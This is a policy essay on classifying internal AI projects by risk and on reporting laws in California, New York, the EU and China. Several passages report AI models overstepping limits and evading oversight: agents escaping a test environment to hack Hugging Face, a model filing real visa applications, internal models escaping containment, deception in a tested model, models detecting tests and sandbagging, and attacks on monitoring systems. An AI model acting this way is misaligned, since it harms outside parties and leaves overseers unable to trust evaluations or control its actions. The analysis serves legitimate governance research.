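A risk level is of little use if two careful people assign different levels to the same project. The best available experiment on this is in Aiken's *Classifying AI Systems* (2021), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Aiken recruited 361 Americans through an online work platform and randomly assigned each to one of four classification frameworks. They read short descriptions of real AI systems, including a missile defence system, a credit scorer and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, and produced 1,831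 classifications. Three of the frameworks covered only a system's autonomy and impact. The fourth had nine dimensions, including the structure of the data and how the model had learned. Aiken called a rating consistent if at least 65% of people agreed on it, and accurate if at least 65% gave the same rating as the experts.

The best of the two-dimension frameworks produced consistent and accurate ratings in only 44% of cases. Impact ratings were consistent for five of eight systems, but autonomy ratings were consistent for only two. In the nine-dimension framework, autonomy ratings were consistent for just one of seven systems, and there the public disagreed with the experts, with 76% choosing medium autonomy where the experts had chosen low. Ratings on technical dimensions were also poor. Only AlphaGo Zero got a consistent and accurate rating for how the model had learned, and ratings of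 data structure were no better than random for three of the seven systems.

The failure on autonomy is a problem for any scale that uses permissions, because autonomy and permissions are closely related. In the experiment, the best two-dimension framework replaced "high", "medium" and "low" autonomy with descriptions of whether the system perceives, decides or acts without a person. People also performed better with a one-page summary of the criteria in front of them. To reduce this problem, a legal scale should therefore describe permissions in concrete terms, such as launching training runs without approval.

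These raters were members of the public working from a paragraph of text, and engineers who know a project would presumably do better. Regulators are in between, since they have expertise but may know little more about an internal project than the company's description of it. Aiken also sent the survey to US officials, but only 11 replied, too few to support a conclusion. Even the experts disagreed about some of the systems, so part of the inconsistency probably comes from the categories and would remain with better-informed raters.

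Companies' own safety frameworks are a weaker basis for consistent risk levels than their detail suggests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored only 51%.

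Companies scored lowest on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that matters most for assigning levels. It covers how much risk a company will accept and what measurements show that it has reached the limit. Even the companies' best practices combined scored only 28%, and every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, and commitments to major steps such as pausing development used phrases like "may consider". Two honest employees could therefore assign different levels to the same project, and an employee under pressure to choose the lower level could easily defend it.

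There are reasons to treat the percentages with some caution. Stelling and colleagues scored what companies had written down, which may be better or worse than what they do, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Nuclear power is also a demanding standard for such a young industry. The study first appeared in December 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy, so the 34% may not describe the current one. The thresholds are still vague, though, as anyone can check by reading them.

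### Models that suspect a test

Even a precise threshold needs a reliable measurement, and models can often detect when they are being tested. Delaney and colleagues include this ability among the skills that a company should report, citing a 2025 paper by Needham and colleagues, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. A model that suspects a test may not behave differently, but testers can't be sure that good behaviour would continue in ordinary use.

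Tests of a model's motives are the evidence most weakened when a model can recognise a test, because they depend on the model believing that nobody is watching. OpenAI gave its models the hardest tasks from a hacking benchmark and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and GPT-6.1 Astra never did. That is a large improvement if Astra thought the situation was real, and a smaller one if it recognised a test. A bad result is much easier to interpret, because a model has little reason to fake misconduct that will get it shelved. OpenAI's testers did find deception in Astra.

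A model can deliberately underperform on capability tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic checked for this when it reviewed Mythos Preview before internal use. Records of permissions are the least vulnerable, because they come from the company's access systems and don't depend on how the model behaves in a test. This is a good reason to consider permissions when assigning the risk level, even though Aiken's participants had trouble with autonomy.

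OpenAI's framework treats any single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do. Where sandbagging is a concern, the framework recommends either using a testing method that overcomes it or making a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability. A classification law could similarly assign a project the higher risk level whenever the company cannot rule it out. OpenAI did something close to this in August, when it tightened the controls on Astra more than three weeks before confirming that the model was Critical.

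## What companies must already tell regulators

Several governments already make AI companies report on their models, and some of these reports cover work that the public never sees. China's research ethics rules come closest to requiring a list of projects, since they put some individual projects on a state register. The closest rule to self-classification is part of the EU AI Act, but it concerns products such as hiring software and has little to do with frontier models. None of these governments asks frontier developers to both list their projects and classify them by risk.

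| Rule | Who reports | What the government receives | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | A registration, and summaries like California's | As in California | Starts January 1, 2027 |
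| Illinois | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports | Varies by document | Enacted |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Notice that a model has reached the threshold | Within two weeks | In force |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it | A safety framework and a report on each model | Before release, with updates | Voluntary means of meeting duties in force |
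| EU AI Act, Articles 6 and 49 | Providers of systems on a list of sensitive uses | The provider's finding that its system is not high-risk | Before sale or use | Starts December 2, 2027 |
| US directive of October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | Announced, with no statute behind it |
| China, ethics review | Institutions doing sensitive research | An entry for each project on a high-risk list | Within 30 days of approval | In force |

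### California's quarterly summaries

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer may choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells the office in writing, and the statute doesn't require the office's approval.

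The duty is to summarise assessments, so a company that assesses less has less to report. It can't avoid assessment altogether, because its published framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. But the company writes the framework, so it can decide whether to assess each model separately or all its internal use together.

Suppose Heron's developer assesses all its internal models together. Its summary for the quarter ending in June might report that the company had reviewed these models and found no material risk of catastrophe. The summary could be honest and lawful without naming Heron or mentioning that the model had begun launching training runs in May. Another company might send ten pages on every model it uses. The office would have trouble comparing the two summaries, and neither company would have to assign any risk levels.

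The definition of catastrophic risk further limits what the summaries cover. The harm must meet the threshold for deaths, injuries or damage. It must also come from a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The cheap training method from the earlier example would probably never appear in a summary, because it did not involve a frontier model.

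The statute requires the office to review the incident reports that developers submit, but it doesn't require anyone to review the summaries. For those, the office must provide a confidential channel and restrict access. Developers submit both kinds of document through the same online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. From January 2027, the office must publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. This report doesn't have to cover the summaries, so the public may not even learn how many companies sent one.

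An earlier version of the bill would have revealed much more. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)*, an analysis from September 2025, lists the changes lawmakers made to address opponents' concerns. They replaced public disclosure of assessments of internal models with the confidential summaries, and they dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The public or an auditor might have noticed if a company left out an important project, but the main outside reader of the summaries is now an office that has no duty to read them.

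### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so there is less than a year of experience to judge it by. In November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a guide to implementing the law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues report that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, with models exploiting previously unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. *Trust but Verify* treats several basic matters as still undecided in California, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort the information they receive about incidents. It calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

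In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The text makes this reading plausible. Nobody has reported any death, injury or catastrophic harm from the attack, so it would qualify only under the rule on deceptive behaviour. That rule makes an exception for tests designed to provoke deception, which might not apply because OpenAI's agents were being tested on hacking skill. But somebody would still have to show that the agents were deceptive and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. According to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,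 who chairs the committee that analysed the bill, considers it unclear whether any incident in the past year was reportable. If lawmakers and officials can't agree whether a widely publicised hack met the threshold, a company privately judging its own less dramatic incident has a lot of room to decide that it doesn't.

The quarterly summaries matter more when the incident rule is narrow, because they could in principle cover a near miss. OpenAI might have described the Hugging Face attack in its next summary, but the law would require this only if the company's assessment of internal use covered it.

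The law's publication requirements have allowed outsiders to complain about possible violations. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, argued in September that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. No court has ruled on this allegation, but the group could make it because OpenAI's commitments were public and anyone could see that the documents were missing. Nobody outside the state government could make a similar complaint about a missing summary on internal use. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had already objected that enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

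OpenAI opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state government published recommendations that go well beyond reporting. The state would set baseline standards and require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment, according to the governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations also call for more transparency about automated AI research. The legislature would have to pass these proposals.

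Bauer-Kahan introduced a bill in December that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, and require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like the Hugging Face attack. The quarterly summaries use the same definition, so companies would have to consider many more ways an internal system could do harm when preparing them. They could still do this in one general assessment without listing their projects.

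### New York and Illinois

Amendments brought New York's RAISE Act close to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require similar summaries of risk from internal use. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. They must also register with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

A financial regulator is a promising recipient for such reports because it already receives confidential filings from banks and insurers, and its examiners are used to asking why figures change from one quarter to the next. But it will need staff who can judge whether a claim about a model's permissions is plausible.

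Illinois has also enacted a law that AEI groups with the other two. A risky project that has not yet caused trouble may appear in neither a company's safety framework nor its incident reports.

All three laws concentrate on frontier models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a response to the New York rules, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this focus misses serious risks from smaller models. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration in which publicly available models, running locally, could power a computer worm that changed its strategy as it spread. A classification duty that listed only a company's largest models would have the same gap. A small internal model with network access could be a high-risk project, as the earlier example of a hundred small agents suggests.

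### Notifying the European Commission

The EU AI Act requires companies to notify the European Commission about any general-purpose model with "systemic risk", which roughly means a model capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the company learns that it will.

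The second trigger makes this duty apply unusually early. Companies plan large training runs and reserve the computing power in advance, so they usually know the total before training ends. If the Act applies to Heron, the Commission could hear about it around January, before anyone had used it. California might have to wait for an assessment of internal use, which might not include the model's name.

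Article 52 also makes the company argue for any exception. A company can submit evidence that a model above the threshold doesn't present systemic risk, but the model stays in the higher category unless the Commission accepts that evidence. If a company fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate it on its own initiative. A classification law could similarly use a simple measurement to set a provisional level for borderline projects and require the company to justify a lower one.

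Article 52, however, only separates models with systemic risk from those without it, and a company may have several in the first group. The Commission would learn in January that Heron was above the threshold, but the notification duty would not require the company to write again in May, when engineers let the model launch training runs.

The code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act's binding duties on risk assessment, adds some of the missing detail. Companies that don't sign it must show compliance by other means. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office their safety framework and a Model Report for each model they put on the market. The report describes the model, explains why the company accepts the remaining risk, and documents its tests and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues quote a passage that also requires the report to describe how the model has been used and is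 expected to be used, including to develop, oversee and evaluate other models.

This passage could reveal a lot about internal use. For example, a company would have to mention that its released model also writes most of its training code. The code of practice also calls for an updated report at least every six months for a company's most capable models on the market, and earlier if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. But the Model Report normally comes at release, so Heron's work from February to November would be visible only if the company treated its internal use as putting the model on the market. That again depends on the legal argument from Pistillo's analysis.

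The EU's incident rules cover more incidents than California's, as the Hugging Face attack shows. Under the code, a company reports a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days of learning of it, even if nobody died. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, although California officials said the company had no duty to report it to them. GovAI adds that the EU regime doesn't require an independent investigation, so regulators received the company's account with no guarantee of an independent one.

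### A company's finding that its system isn't high-risk

The best legal model for self-classification is in a different part of the AI Act. Annex III of the Act lists uses that are presumptively high-risk, including in hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. Article 6(3) lets the provider of a listed system conclude that its own system isn't high-risk, if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

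- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them unless a person reviews the result;
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

An employer might build a tool to copy details from job applications into a table. Hiring is on the list, but copying is a narrow procedural task, so the employer could reasonably conclude that the tool isn't high-risk. If the employer then has the tool score applicants by their likely performance, the tool is profiling people, and the Act always treats a listed system that profiles people as high-risk.

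Article 6(4) requires the provider to document its reasoning before selling or using the system, and to give the document to national authorities if they ask. Article 49 requires the provider to register the system in an EU database, even though the provider has concluded that the strict rules don't apply. Article 80 lets an authority re-examine the classification and order corrections, with fines for a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

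This arrangement already includes most of the proposed duty, on a smaller scale. The law sets the criteria, the company applies them, the result goes on a register, and an official can reopen it. It also covers internal tools, such as a hiring system that an employer builds for its own use. But Annex III has no entry for AI research, so it does not cover Heron's work writing training data and launching training runs. A developer's hiring tool could therefore be on the EU register while its most powerful research system is not.

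In November 2025, the Commission proposed removing the registration requirement for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. The proposal was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU technology law. Providers would still have documented their reasoning, but authorities would have had to know which providers to ask for it. Kwon and Casper found the same weakness in the US Senate bill. In May 2026, negotiators for the Council and the European Parliament agreed to keep the registration requirement and to postpone the rules for listed systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027.

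Because of the postponement, nobody yet knows how often providers will classify their systems as exempt from the strict rules, or how often authorities will disagree. The AI Act is therefore a useful drafting precedent, but it offers no evidence about whether providers will classify honestly. The four conditions also rely on words such as "narrow" and "preparatory", and Aiken's experiment gives some reason to doubt that different people would apply them the same way.

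### Federal measures in the United States

In 2024, the US government came close to requiring reports on planned AI projects. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies developing or intending to develop very large models to report their training plans, how they protected the models' weights, and the results of safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter.

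Under the proposed rule, a company would have notified the bureau if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations during the quarter or planned to within the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions for the company to answer. Heron's training in January would have appeared in a report from the previous autumn if the model was large enough. That is earlier than any of the American state laws would have required a report, and the requirement would have applied whether or not the company released the model. But companies would have listed large training runs without assigning risk levels, and they would have had to report later changes to a model's permissions only if the bureau asked about them.

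The bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order on his first day in office in January 2025. No general federal duty has replaced it. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found that US law contained no broad requirement to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities that had not yet caused concrete harm.

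Every state also requires notice when certain personal data leaks, and a company listed on the stock market must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. The rule for listed companies may matter more to AI developers as they go public. Anthropic filed for a planned public offering in October 2026. But an incident that concerns regulators may not be material to investors. For example, an internal model that disabled its monitor for an hour might not affect revenue. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it publicly.

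The federal government has instead relied mainly on agreements and public pressure. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The White House then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's plan may allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could write common risk levels, so companies would no longer each use their own scale. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026) that self-regulation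 can work but needs collaboration with the government and others.

In its first action, the task force told AI developers that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and act quickly to remedy any harm. It was responding to a disclosure by Anthropic that one of the company's models, while practising on a copy of a government form, had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. The model filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August, none of which the department processed (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, describes the directive as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

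The directive uses the word "must", but no statute appears to support it. Merken and Scarcella had found no general reporting duty a few weeks earlier, and a task force can't create one by announcing it. The next steps also suggest that the system was still being designed. The task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for companies to report incidents. A day later, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training.

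At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. The directive is best understood as a demand backed by strong political pressure. The government buys the companies' products and can create difficulties for them in other ways. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Companies may also have some incentives to comply. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report incidents, but it appeared on the news page of a software vendor, Emergent, and is weaker evidence than an official document.

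Even a binding version would cover only incidents. The visa episode illustrates what a classification report could add. If the company had recorded that the model could reach live websites, a grid like the one in the previous section would have given the test a higher permissions score, and the regulator might have asked about that access before the first application in May. But the regulator might also have missed it, since the company apparently expected the model to use a practice form and could have rated the test as sealed in good faith.

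### China's register of research projects

China already requires institutions to sort research by ethical risk and register some of the results with the state. Its trial measures on the ethics review of science and technology took effect in December 2023 and cover universities, research institutes and companies. They apply to AI as well as to medicine and the life sciences. An institution whose AI research involves ethically sensitive matters must set up an ethics committee to review projects before they begin.

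The amount of review depends on the risk. A project with no more than minimal risk can go through a simplified procedure with a few committee members, while an ordinary project gets a full committee review. For projects on a national high-risk list, the institution must obtain a second review after committee approval, from outside experts convened by a government department. The measures waive this second review if another state approval process already covers the project's ethics.

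After a listed project is approved, the institution has 30 days to enter it on a national platform, along with the committee's opinion and the experts' review. The committee must then normally check the project at least every six months, compared with every twelve months for other projects. The institution also reports on its listed projects every year. Regulators therefore receive information even about research that may never become a product, which is more than any American or European rule on AI requires.

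The risks on the list are rather different from those that concern Western lawmakers. They include algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness, highly autonomous decision systems for settings with risks to safety or health, and systems that combine people and machines in ways that strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health. A chatbot that discusses politics might qualify more easily than Heron, which would need to count as an autonomous decision system in a setting with safety risks. A committee at Heron's developer could reasonably decide that a computing cluster isn't such a setting.

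The measures also require more than the proposed duty would, because a company must get approval for a listed project before proceeding, rather than only report it. The Chinese system therefore resembles a licence for the highest tier and self-regulation for the rest. But the institution's own committee still does the initial sorting, and it has the same reason as any company to keep a project off the list. In August 2025, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published for comment a draft version specifically for AI, which kept the basic arrangement of committees, risk-based procedures and expert review.

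### What a fuller disclosure would contain

These laws don't specify what a report on internal use should include. In April 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a list of 15 questions in four categories. They intended it for companies' public documents and for confidential reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. Companies could use the same answers in all of them.

| Category | What the company would disclose | What the laws collect now |
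|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to released ones; scores on tests of AI research and software engineering; sudden gains over public models; the share of internal computing used to run them | The EU code asks about capabilities, mostly at release. SB 53 specifies nothing. |
| Usage | The kinds of task; how long models work without human steering; the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews | The EU code asks for a description of use. SB 53 specifies nothing. |
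| Safety measures | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of tests for misalignment | The EU code asks about safeguards. SB 53 requires a framework that explains the company's approach. |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; staff policies; planned responses to bad behaviour; how the company reviews its practices | Frameworks describe general procedures. New York will also know who the developers are. |

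The questions about usage would add the most to what California receives. In April, Heron's developer might answer that its models work unsteered for minutes and that a human expert reviews nearly every change to the training process. By June, it might answer that the models work unsteered for days and that an expert reviews about half the changes. A regulator could see the difference without understanding the model's design, and the company would have trouble hiding it in a general statement that risk remained low. The answers are also fairly easy to check against the company's logs.

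Capability scores go out of date sooner. Charnock and colleagues suggest RE-Bench, which tests AI research skills, and SWE-Bench Pro, which tests software engineering. They acknowledge that the most capable models may be approaching the maximum score on these benchmarks. Once several models are close to it, their scores no longer distinguish them. A law should therefore let the regulator change the tests without new legislation.

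On safety measures, the list covers how a company has tried to defeat its own controls. In one test of this kind, David Rein of the research group METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A company could answer a less specific question by reporting only that it has a monitor. Disclosure also seems a smaller change than it might appear, since companies already volunteer some comparable figures. Anthropic, for example, has reported that its staff's productivity rose fourfold on average with Mythos Preview.

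The list includes no question about risk level. Most of its questions also concern a company's internal models as a group, and an average can hide the project that matters most. If people review 99 internal uses but not Heron's, the company can truthfully report that people review 99% of its uses. Separate answers for each project would be more informative, but a company with 200 projects would then have to submit 3,000 answers. A workable rule might require a one-line entry and a risk level for every project, and full answers only for those at the higher levels. Companies would then have another reason to rate their projects low, because a low rating would spare them most of the paperwork.

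## The argument for a compulsory duty, premise by premise

Existing laws already collect some of what a classification report would contain. A legislator who wants to require the rest needs a reason, and the argument for doing so has five premises:

1. Internal work can cause severe harm before any release.
2. Regulators cannot learn of dangerous internal work in time by other means.
3. Companies can classify their projects at a tolerable cost.
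4. Regulators who hold the classification will act on it in ways that reduce harm.
5. Voluntary sharing is not enough.

The argument for the duty depends on all five premises. If regulators could learn about dangerous projects in a less burdensome way, for example, there would be little point in making companies classify them. The weakest premise is that regulators will act on the reports in ways that reduce harm, because it depends on agencies whose capacity is uncertain and whose powers over internal work are still mostly proposed.

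### Harm before release

AI models have already caused trouble outside the companies that built them while still in training or testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and one of Anthropic's models submitted real visa applications. MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) cites reports that internal models escaped at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Rocco's *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* also mentions a cyber incident at Meta.

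Nobody has reported a death or a billion-dollar loss from any of these incidents. They are good evidence that containment fails, but whether a failure would be catastrophic depends on what the escaped model can do. The best example is Astra, which OpenAI released 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical for cybersecurity. During that time, the company had a model, unavailable to the public, that might have been able to break into well-defended systems without human direction.

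The time between internal use and release varies widely. It was about six months for GPT-4, which launched in 2023, and at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Two models from two companies don't establish a trend. GPT-6.1 Astra may never be released, because OpenAI shelved its release.

Companies may keep more of their models internal. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The report relies on insiders and doesn't measure how far ahead the internal models are. But if companies do stop releasing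 their best models, any rule that applies only from release will miss them.

Even a lead of a few weeks can matter. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure, an internal model six months ahead of a company's public one may have abilities that nobody outside the company has tested.

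### How far companies have automated their research

Internal models also do a growing share of the work of building their successors, so a fault in one model could affect the next. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern (Help Net Security, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*). The system can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Willison (2026), who writes about software and AI, says in response to OpenAI's account of its own researchers that their work with coding agents increased sharply in 2026.

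Google DeepMind was more cautious in October. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. But The News International reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent gains in an interview published on November 29.

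These accounts are hard to compare because they measure different things. The length of the tasks a model can finish is weak evidence of how much of a company's research it does, and a person who "contributed" to a code change may have redesigned it or only fixed a comment. ARI would make every developer report the same auditable measures, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of autonomous outputs that a person examines. Companies' own estimates, such as the equivalent hours of researchers' time, would only supplement these measures.

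Experts also disagree about where automation leads. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect fully automated research and perhaps a rapid acceleration that people would struggle to understand or control. Others regard AI as a mundane extension of the software researchers already use.

Given this disagreement, a sceptic might reasonably say that it is too early to legislate. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a similar argument about 2023 and 2024. Regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and a technology's effects can be hard to anticipate until it is too late to manage them easily, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. A law written in those years might have created low-value compliance work while missing the most important risks, so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. Amodei now thinks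 the risks are clear enough for binding rules.

The objection has less force against a reporting duty than against a ban, because a badly drawn risk level under a reporting duty wastes some effort but doesn't stop a project. The duty would also produce the evidence that sceptics want. ARI argues that the evidence on whether automated research accelerates or stalls is currently in internal deployments, which companies have incentives to keep private.

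The objection is stronger when it concerns the criteria. An article in Lawfare criticizes many state and federal bills for treating AI as a static, uniform technology. ARI would address this by putting broad categories in the statute, leaving the measurement rules to a regulator, and ending the regime after nine years unless Congress renews it. That approach seems sensible for risk levels too, because the tests used to set them go out of date within months.

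### Why testing before release comes too late

Tests before release would miss a model like Heron that never leaves the company, though some people who accept these risks might still prefer to rely on them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and proposed mandatory third-party testing, with a government power to block the release of models that pose unacceptable risks. The comparison supports earlier oversight, because an experimental aircraft in the United States needs a certificate before its first test flight, long before any passenger can board it.

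By November, Amodei wanted oversight of internal work too. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he called for a risk assessment every time a company begins training a new frontier model or deploys one internally. He also wanted the government to be able to block internal training and deployment that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. His change of position is notable because the rule would constrain his own company, though one executive's view doesn't settle the question.

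### Other ways for regulators to find out

Kwon and Casper concluded that regulators can't reliably identify internal systems on their own. Regulators might still learn about them from employees, journalists, government testers or outside evaluators, and some of these sources improved during 2026.

ARI's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) cites the national security testing agreements that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI models. Executive Order 14409 also set up a classified government assessment of models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

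The government has been willing to act on what it learns. According to ARI's blueprint, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases using criteria it has not specified. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a de facto licensing system and notes that it is unclear which models it covers. A company that never plans to release a model might never encounter this system.

Periodic reports may also arrive too late. Suppose a company uses a model internally for six weeks before announcing it, and reports every 13 weeks. If the model's first day of use is unrelated to the reporting calendar, a report will fall due during those six weeks only about 46% of the time (6 in 13). A model used internally for six months before its announcement would be in use for two reports. ARI would address this with an additional filing within four business days after a company discovers a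 material change in how far it has automated its research. This filing is based on the 8-K, which publicly traded companies file when something important happens between quarterly reports. The regulator could have learned about Heron's new permissions from such a filing in May, instead of from a later summary.

The best alternative to classification is embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with nearly the same access as an employee. According to ARI (2026), the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI committed to independent evaluators in September. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, and he would require all frontier companies to admit them.

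The premise that regulators have no other way to learn of dangerous projects in time is fairly convincing today, but would be less so if Amodei's proposal became law. A good evaluator might notice a dangerous project that the company had rated low or left off its list. If a law required evaluators to report such discoveries to a regulator, the classification duty would add less. The duty would still help a few evaluators in a company with 200 projects decide where to look first.

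### What classification would cost

Frontier developers already do much of the necessary work. METR compared the published safety policies of a dozen companies and found that capability thresholds were a common element. Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview before staff could use it. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of internal use. Starting January 1, 2028, Illinois will also require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

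A company without a policy could start from a free template from METR (2025), which has sections on risk tiers and on how soon the company expects its models to reach higher tiers. METR warns that the template isn't state-of-the-art and doesn't believe it reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The following estimate covers a company with 200 projects that writes a short entry for each one every quarter and gives full answers for the ten it rates High. The hours in the estimate are assumptions.

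| Task each quarter | Number | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short entry with a risk level and reasons | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| Full answers for a High project | 10 | 80 | 800 |
| Total | | | 1,200 |

This comes to 4,800 hours a year, or the work of fewer than three full-time employees. If each employee costs $500,000 a year, the company would spend about $1.3 million annually.

Whether that cost is tolerable depends on the size of the company. ARI would cover developers that have trained or started training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The smallest of these would spend the equivalent of 1.3% of their training budget on classification. The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June has a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, but it covers only companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI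 or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For a company spending $1 billion, classification would cost about 0.13% of that amount. If the estimate of hours is ten times too low, the cost rises to 1.3% for that company and 13% for the smallest company under ARI's plan.

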